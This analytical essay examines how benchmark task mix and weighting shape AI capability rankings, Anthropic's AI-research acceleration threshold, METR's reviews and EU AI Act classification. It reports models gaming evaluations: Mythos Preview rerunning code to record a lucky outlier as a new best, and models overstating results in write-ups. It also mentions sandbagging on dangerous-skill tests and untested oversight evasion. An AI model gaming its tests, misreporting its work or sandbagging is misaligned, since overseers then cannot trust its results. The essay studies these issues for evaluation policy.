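Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

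If scores rise together because of companies' priorities, the correlation could weaken when those priorities change. Scores in a field that developers lost interest in would fall behind, and the weight on that field would begin to affect rankings.

"Claudiness" is modest evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' training methods also fit this explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training a model jointly on "hundreds of downstream domains" and reports consistent gains in every one. With training that broad, scores could rise together even if nothing learned in one field helped in another.

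Some evidence supports the other side. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which their developers probably hadn't trained them to play. On a large programming test, models also did nearly as well in rarely used languages as in common ones. Both worlds are extremes, and a mixture seems likely.

#### Removing one ability

Moonshot, a Chinese company, also tried to separate one ability from the rest when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 for anyone to download. During development, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary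 coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%.

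The fall from 90.5% to 81% shows that a developer can lower one ability by choosing what to train on. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The lower score would reduce an index of ten equally weighted tests by less than one point, so people who saw only the index would hardly notice. They would also hardly notice if another developer added security material and raised the ability by the same amount. The correlation between hacking and other abilities depends on what developers choose to train on.

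The released model scored 81%, up from K3's 33.3%, so it kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points gained since K3, or 83%. (Measured in log-odds, as on METR's curves, it kept 73%.) Much of what makes a model good at hacking apparently comes with being good at code, as the deep explanation would predict. A high general score is therefore still a reason to suspect that a model can hack, even if its developer has removed the obvious lessons.

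Both halves of the result are imperfect measurements. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. Measuring how separate hacking is from programming would also require comparing the two versions on ordinary coding tests. If removing the security material also lowered those scores, the two abilities would be more closely linked than the 9.5 points suggest.

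### Tasks outside the test

A high correlation among twelve benchmarks can't show how models would do on a thirteenth. Suppose someone adds a test to Zhu's twelve, and one buyer counts it for a thirteenth of the total while another counts it for half. The buyers will rank one pair of models in 14 differently if the new test has the same correlation of 0.79 with the others, and nearly one pair in four if it is unrelated to them.

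Zhu had a good reason to leave the only candidate benchmark with images out of the main analysis. Requiring it would have cut the complete sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. But vision is one of the abilities that set Claude apart in Epoch AI's data, so excluding the benchmark may partly explain the average of 0.79.

Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning. Tested abilities may therefore rise together because they are all easy to train, while untested ones, such as care coordination, lag behind unnoticed. Dhar and colleagues found a weak link between models' puzzle-solving and people's preferences, which is slight evidence that such gaps exist.

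Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. A published collection of such tests could also make scores seem to follow general capability less closely than they do, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

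### Close competitors

Most people don't choose between the best model and one from two years ago. They choose between a few recent models that are close together, and there the reply is much weaker. A table of test results from NIST, the US government's standards agency, illustrates this with some older models. It covers eight benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity and two in mathematics. These are the averages with equal weights, and with either pair counted twice:

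| Model | Equal weights | Mathematics counts double | Cybersecurity counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72.6 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 48.8 |

GPT-5 comes first in every column, and DeepSeek R1, which scored lowest on all eight benchmarks, comes last. Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking are almost level with equal weights, and their order depends on which subject counts double. The rankings agree closely across all four models, but that doesn't help a buyer choosing between the middle two.

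Removing the weakest models from the list lowers the correlation between tests. Suppose that 79% of the variation on each of twelve tests comes from general ability and 21% is particular to that test. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only a quarter as large, while the variation particular to each test stays the same. The correlation between tests would then be 0.19 instead of 0.79, and the two buyers with opposed priorities would disagree about one pair of models in six instead of one in 21.

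These figures are invented, but Zhu's advice depends on the same point. A leaderboard that mixes models released months apart ranks them largely by release date. A buyer comparing models from the same period should look at the benchmarks separately.

The earlier Kimi K3 shows that models with similar scores on popular benchmarks can differ widely in specific abilities. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that in July 2026 K3 came close to leading models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in mathematics and hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested its hacking on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine.

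### Rankings and thresholds

Even if every choice of weights ranks the models in the same order, the weights can still determine whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Suppose an older model scores 60 on coding and 40 on hacking, a newer one scores 80 and 60, and a regulator requires extra safeguards at a combined score of 70. The newer model reaches 70 only if coding counts for at least half of the combined score.

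| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% coding, 30% hacking | 54 | 74 |
| 30% coding, 70% hacking | 46 | 66 |

The newer model scores 20 points higher than the older one under both sets of weights, but it needs the safeguards only under the first. If every model scores 20 points lower on hacking than on coding, moving weight between the two shifts all the totals by the same amount, so the totals before and after the shift have a correlation of exactly 1. The regulator can't rely on Wilks' theorem for reassurance, because the theorem concerns how totals vary together, not how high they are.

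A threshold on hacking alone would avoid that problem, but a general score is a poor substitute for the hacking test. If a regulator had set the threshold at 85% on Moonshot's test, removing the security material would have dropped K3.1 Pro below it, while a ten-test index moved by less than a point.

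## How does the task mix affect thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research concerns how fast a combined score rises rather than how high it is. Changing the task mix can change that speed even if every ranking stays the same.

### A threshold on speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for AI research as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or another input.

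If Anthropic's models never gained more than 15 points a year on some index before AI was much help, the first condition requires a gain of 30 points a year, whether the models score 100 or 200 at the time.

Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. The company wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Under the version of the policy in force in April 2026, AI would also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

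A threshold based on "overall" AI progress depends on the task mix. Models might improve twice as fast as before at programming but no faster at judging which experiments are worth running. Whether the overall rate of progress has doubled then depends on how much weight each ability gets.

### How Anthropic measures the speed

By April 2026, Anthropic's older tests could no longer show that its models were below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model made a piece of code run 399 times faster in one task. Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of expert work. In another task, Mythos Preview sped up the training of a language model 52-fold, where a fourfold gain would match four to eight hours of work. It fell short on a compiler-writing task, passing 77% of the complex tests when the mark was 90%.

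Failing these tasks would have been good evidence that a model couldn't do much AI research. Passing them is weaker evidence that it can, because they are well defined and easy to mark, unlike much of a researcher's job.

Anthropic therefore began to measure how fast its models were improving overall. Its measure, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The calculation covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public data with the private, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

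To look for a speed-up, Anthropic takes its own models in order of release, keeps only those that set a new high, and uses the best setting of each. It picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. It then calculates

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before the breakpoint}}$$

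A rise from 15 points a year to 30 gives a ratio of 2. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

A single model's score can produce a range that wide. Suppose scores had risen steadily by 15 points a year, and the newest model scores 5 points above the trend. A straight line drawn to it from a breakpoint two months earlier rises 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 points, or 45 points a year, which is 3 times the earlier rate. A line from a breakpoint eight months earlier rises 10 + 5 = 15 points, or 22.5 a year, which is 1.5 times the earlier rate. Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points and didn't know whether later models would continue the new trend.

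Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. Another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. The company used the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this was also a selection. Staff presumably track the abilities they are trying to improve, so those abilities may improve faster than others.

To calculate error bars for the scores, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows whether a few unusual benchmarks strongly affect a score. It can't reveal a bias in the whole collection, because if 60% of the benchmarks are about coding, roughly 60% of each random sample will be too. Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and found the slope ratio relatively stable, which is a better check on the task mix. But removing families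 can't show what would happen if the collection contained more tests of an ability it barely covers.

Mythos Preview's score also had wide error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

### Giving coding more weight

Suppose an index consists of coding benchmarks and benchmarks of research judgment. Before the breakpoint, scores on both rose by 10 points a year. Afterwards coding rises by 30 points a year, while judgment still rises by 10. If the index is a weighted average and coding's share of the weight is $c$, the slope ratio is

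$$\frac{30c + 10(1-c)}{10} = 1 + 2c$$

| Coding's share of the weight | Points gained per year after the breakpoint | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 25 | 2.5 |

The same models reach the threshold or miss it depending on whether coding makes up half of the index. This can happen without anyone deliberately setting the weights. If 40 of 100 equally weighted benchmarks are about coding, the ratio is 1.8. If staff then add 25 more coding benchmarks because they find them useful, coding's share rises to 52% and the ratio to 2.04.

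These figures don't apply directly to the AECI because it isn't a weighted average. But extra benchmarks also give a subject more influence in the AECI, so adding coding tests should move its ratio in the same direction.

Giving coding a large share of the index can be reasonable, because AI research involves a lot of programming and coding ability would help drive a feedback loop. But Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress. A coding-heavy index may give good early warning that research is about to speed up, yet be a poor measure of how fast models are improving at everything else.

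The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. On these measures, the trend for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep as for other models. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It also uses automatically marked programming tasks, but gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML scores didn't accelerate because developers haven't recently trained models for such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might also have gone undetected. If the training explanation is right, the ratio depends on the kinds of coding test in an index as well as their number.

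### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It accepted that progress had sped up but gave four reasons to think AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made their advances without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive.

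It also pointed out that the bend reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI that helped must have been an earlier model. That is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop, since an earlier model could have started one.

The third reason was that progress doesn't speed up as much as staff productivity does. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that this fourfold gain less than doubled the pace of progress. It thought doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold gain in productivity.

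Cotra's later estimate is much lower. She treats capability as the product of computing power and better methods. To double overall progress through better methods alone, researchers would have to find them perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to speed up by a factor of $2^2 = 4$ to $3^2 = 9$. She raises this to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

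By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from internal models. That is enough for a doubling by Cotra's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's April estimate. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain, and people are probably not good at judging how much faster they work, especially when the gain is large on some tasks and small on others.

Anthropic's last reason was that when it followed up on early reports of Mythos Preview making major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

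The main reason was separate from these four. Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos Preview every day and that it did not seem close to being able to replace them, particularly the senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Staff reported weaknesses in managing vague, week-long projects, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work, and taste.

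The examples are informative because they are so unlike the test suite. When asked to write a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors that the user had to catch. When optimising some code, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. A colleague would complain about that behaviour, but an automatic test that accepts the fastest recorded time might reward it.

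The model did extremely well on research tasks a computer could mark and much less well on the ones Anthropic's staff met in a normal week. Anthropic gave more weight to the ordinary work. That seems right for deciding whether AI can replace researchers, but AI could also double the pace of progress by being extraordinarily good at a few important things. Anthropic considered this and thought it unlikely.

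### From the February report to the November announcement

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research was very low. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It thought an internal staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

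METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and the survey. Readers therefore could not judge whether Anthropic's tasks resembled the research they were supposed to represent.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

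A gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to mean anything. In the invented index above, moving 1.5 percentage points of weight from judgment to coding would close it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

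METR published that review on November 5 with a longer study, for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. That partly supports what Anthropic had written about Mythos Preview.

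METR's main public estimate came from the AECI. The same scores support quite different ratios:

| What the estimate includes | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Internal models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A sudden jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

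The figure of 1.7 comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in speed before or after it, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. The difference between a jump and a steeper line matters for forecasts because only the steeper line keeps adding gains.

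METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both explanations involve the choice of tasks, since tuning helps only on abilities the benchmarks reward.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

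METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limit and summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If progress on loosely specified tasks hasn't sped up, that summary is too broad, and an index with more of those tasks would have a lower ratio.

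That same week Anthropic had told investors, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, a judgment "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

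The policy allows this, since expected progress counts as well as observed progress. It also makes sense as a precaution. When reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, the data can't show whether the true figure is above 2, and a decision depends on which mistake would be worse. A false alarm might waste Anthropic's money and time, while a late alarm might leave too little time to react to a feedback loop. Deciding how much of one risk to accept to avoid the other is a value choice. But the announcement now depends on the company's forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than an index.

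### What other developers count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The average covers very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

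If those were the only two kinds of task, the total would depend on the mix like this:

| Share of monitoring tasks | Share of serving-code tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 36% |
| 39% | 61% | 46% |
| 70% | 30% | 63% |

OpenAI's researchers partly determine this mix by choosing which tasks to delegate. If they stop delegating tasks that usually fail, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If a good month encourages them to delegate harder tasks, the rate may fall. Better agents probably explain much of the doubling since March, given its size, but a fixed set of tasks would provide a cleaner comparison.

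Averages of this kind also add up results on tasks that depend on one another. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and half deciding what to try. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the deciding. A week's work then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, even though the average of the two speed-ups is 5.5. If AI did the coding instantly, the researcher would still work only twice as fast.

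Output can grow much more than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR estimates that the company's progress has increased by a factor of about two.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people will keep handing over whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will spend their own time on the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. If he is right, a set of separate tasks will systematically miss the part of research that limits its speed. His argument is weaker if researchers can reorganise the work. Someone with cheap, fast coding agents and enough computing power could run twenty mediocre experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

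Google DeepMind used a measure more like Anthropic's. Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

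Google DeepMind may have gained less from AI than Anthropic has. But an index with 25% coding and an index with 75% could also give ratios of 1.5 and 2.5 for identical models, so comparing the two companies' results requires knowing what their indices contain. A steady index also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. This could explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

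Anthropic treats a steady index as good evidence that AI isn't accelerating progress. That inference is sound only if the index covers the abilities that would improve faster. A developer could miss a sudden, large improvement in its models' ability to plan research if its benchmarks tested mainly knowledge and coding.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two studies from October 2026 tested abilities closer to the centre of research and gave opposite impressions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

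Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

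*TasteVal* might suggest that AI already has better research judgment than the experts, while Epoch AI's study might suggest that AI can't do original research at all. These conclusions differ partly because the studies used different tasks. Choosing the next experiment well means working efficiently within a given problem, and each result shows whether the last choice was good. Inventing a method may require an idea that can't be reached through a series of small improvements.

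The standards of comparison also differ, which may matter as much. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with individual experts working on set tasks, while Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already succeeded. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and nobody builds a test around those, so the models were measured against the best of what a whole field had produced. A recruited expert with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain.

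The studies also used different models. Opus 5.5 appeared at least two months after Fable 5. If efficiency doubles every three months, it improves by a factor of about 1.6 in two months. That is too little to explain such different impressions, but it is another reason not to attribute the whole gap to the tasks. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving *TasteVal*'s experts Epoch AI's problem and running the same models in both studies. If the experts also reached only a tenth of the gain, the standard of comparison would explain most of the contrast.

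Other evidence suggests the kind of task does matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In METR's November update, models also did worse on the tasks that require judgment, which Newsroom America describes as relevant to automating AI research. AI has succeeded mostly on problems with a clear measure of success, which also make up most of the benchmarks behind the slope ratios.

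How much each study should count towards a threshold depends on where AI progress comes from. If most of it comes from thousands of well-chosen experiments, *TasteVal* measures the ability that matters, and Anthropic has good reason to expect rapid acceleration. If it depends on occasional inventions, Epoch AI's result should count for more. Where progress comes from is a factual question, and developers' records of which changes improved their past models would help answer it, but developers keep most of those records private.

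## Which dangers do capability tests cover, and which do they miss?

Research acceleration is only one of the dangers that thresholds are meant to catch. Others, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, depend on particular harmful skills, which a general score can overstate or understate.

Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten skills, including hacking. A regulator requires extra safeguards for any system that averages at least 70, while experts consider a system dangerous once it scores 80 on hacking.

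| | Hacking | Each of the other nine skills | Average | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90 | 55 | 58.5 | No |
| All-rounder | 30 | 85 | 79.5 | Yes |

The regulator restricts the wrong system. If the all-rounder then gains ten points on each of the nine harmless skills, its average rises by nine points, though it is no better at hacking. Giving hacking more weight is a poor remedy, because hacking would have to make up about 43% of the index for the specialist to reach 70, and the index would then be largely a hacking test.

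Gaps this wide should be rare, because a model's scores on different tests tend to rise together. But developers can change a single skill through training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

### A general test in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses a general judgment of capability to decide which models face its strictest rules. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities is considered to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

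Harm isn't part of this definition, so a model could qualify by excelling at translation and mathematics. The definition is also relative, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears, even though older models remain as dangerous as before.

In practice, the Act relies heavily on computing power to identify models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its training data, how many people and businesses use it, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The evaluation criteria include the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy, and the tools it can use.

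Anyone counting tasks has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Translation between the EU's 24 official languages could count as one task, or as 552 if each direction between each pair is counted separately. Helping to make a biological weapon might count as one. The annex has no rule for counting tasks and doesn't give dangerous ones more weight.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, expect benchmarks to be "of fundamental importance" for classifying models under the EU AI Act. But after reviewing about 110 critical studies, they urge policymakers to use benchmarks with caution. More now depends on the classification because, under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

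A general test makes sense as a first step because it is fairly cheap and selects the models that need closer testing for particular dangers. Its weakness is that it would miss the specialist in the table, which would be tested further only if its training used enough computing power or the Commission had another reason to examine its hacking ability. The Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold and add benchmarks, so the Commission could partly correct this without new legislation.

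### What six popular benchmarks cover

The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that they must assess:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down

The code also lists abilities and tendencies that could contribute to these risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how many benchmark questions test them. They chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers report using, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 difficult questions. Together, the six contain 194,955 questions.

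Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions using the code's 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
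|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

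The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. They also depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. Bias accounts for 29% of all the questions, but its share falls to 17.2% when each benchmark counts equally, because nearly all the bias questions come from one benchmark.

The large figures are less reliable than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, so they mainly test knowledge. The study's count of 115,700 MMLU questions presumably includes practice questions distributed with the exam, which itself has 14,042. In Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini gave the hallucination label to 1,852 questions and the label for using capabilities harmfully to the same number. This suggests that it often applied the two labels together rather than independently.

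The zeros are more believable, since it is hard to see how a multiple-choice exam could test whether a model hides its actions from the people supervising it. But they cover only six sets of questions with fixed answers. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety, and SecureBio's biosecurity test, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The six also don't include Cybench, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as 40 professional-level security challenges.

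*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) restates the finding as zero coverage across "the entire public benchmark corpus". That claim is too broad, since METR's published tests, for example, include machine-learning work, which is relevant to automated AI research.

Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks cover each of the four systemic risks. Coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The code doesn't specify which abilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so the researchers had to decide, and they counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. If only those count, manipulation is covered about as little as the other three risks.

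### Do private tests fill the gap?

Private tests cover some of what the six benchmarks miss. OpenAI tests cyber skills on 15 simulated computer networks, and Anthropic runs its own tests of AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

The evidence is weaker for abilities such as evading oversight. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found the evidence on loss of control scattered and unevenly evaluated. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Such work could address the abilities missing from current tests more directly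 than another exam would.

Even if a developer tests for everything on the code's list, outsiders usually can't see which tasks it used or what it counted as success. Prandi and colleagues regard this as part of the gap, since public accountability requires evidence the public can see. They have a point, but publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and developers could train their models on published questions. Letting independent assessors see the tests and report on their quality avoids much of this risk.

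Developers normally want high scores, but on private tests of dangerous skills, a low score may also save them the cost of extra safeguards. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can program a model to underperform on chosen tests, a practice called sandbagging. A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for severe risks, proposes using testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, making a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

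### Which dangers developers track

Setting a separate threshold for each danger avoids the problem with averages, but someone then has to decide which dangers get one. OpenAI tracks a danger if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Dangers that don't meet the criteria can become research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

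*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the thresholds in a recent version of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists its own thresholds, shown here as of September 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Not named by GovAI | Threshold |
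| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Not named by GovAI | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models acting against their developers | Research categories | Threshold for high-stakes sabotage | Exploratory threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Not named by GovAI | Threshold |

The three companies agree on biological weapons and AI research but differ on much of the rest. A company can take a danger seriously without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave selected organisations early access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. But when a threshold is written down, outsiders know in advance what should trigger a response and can complain if it never comes.

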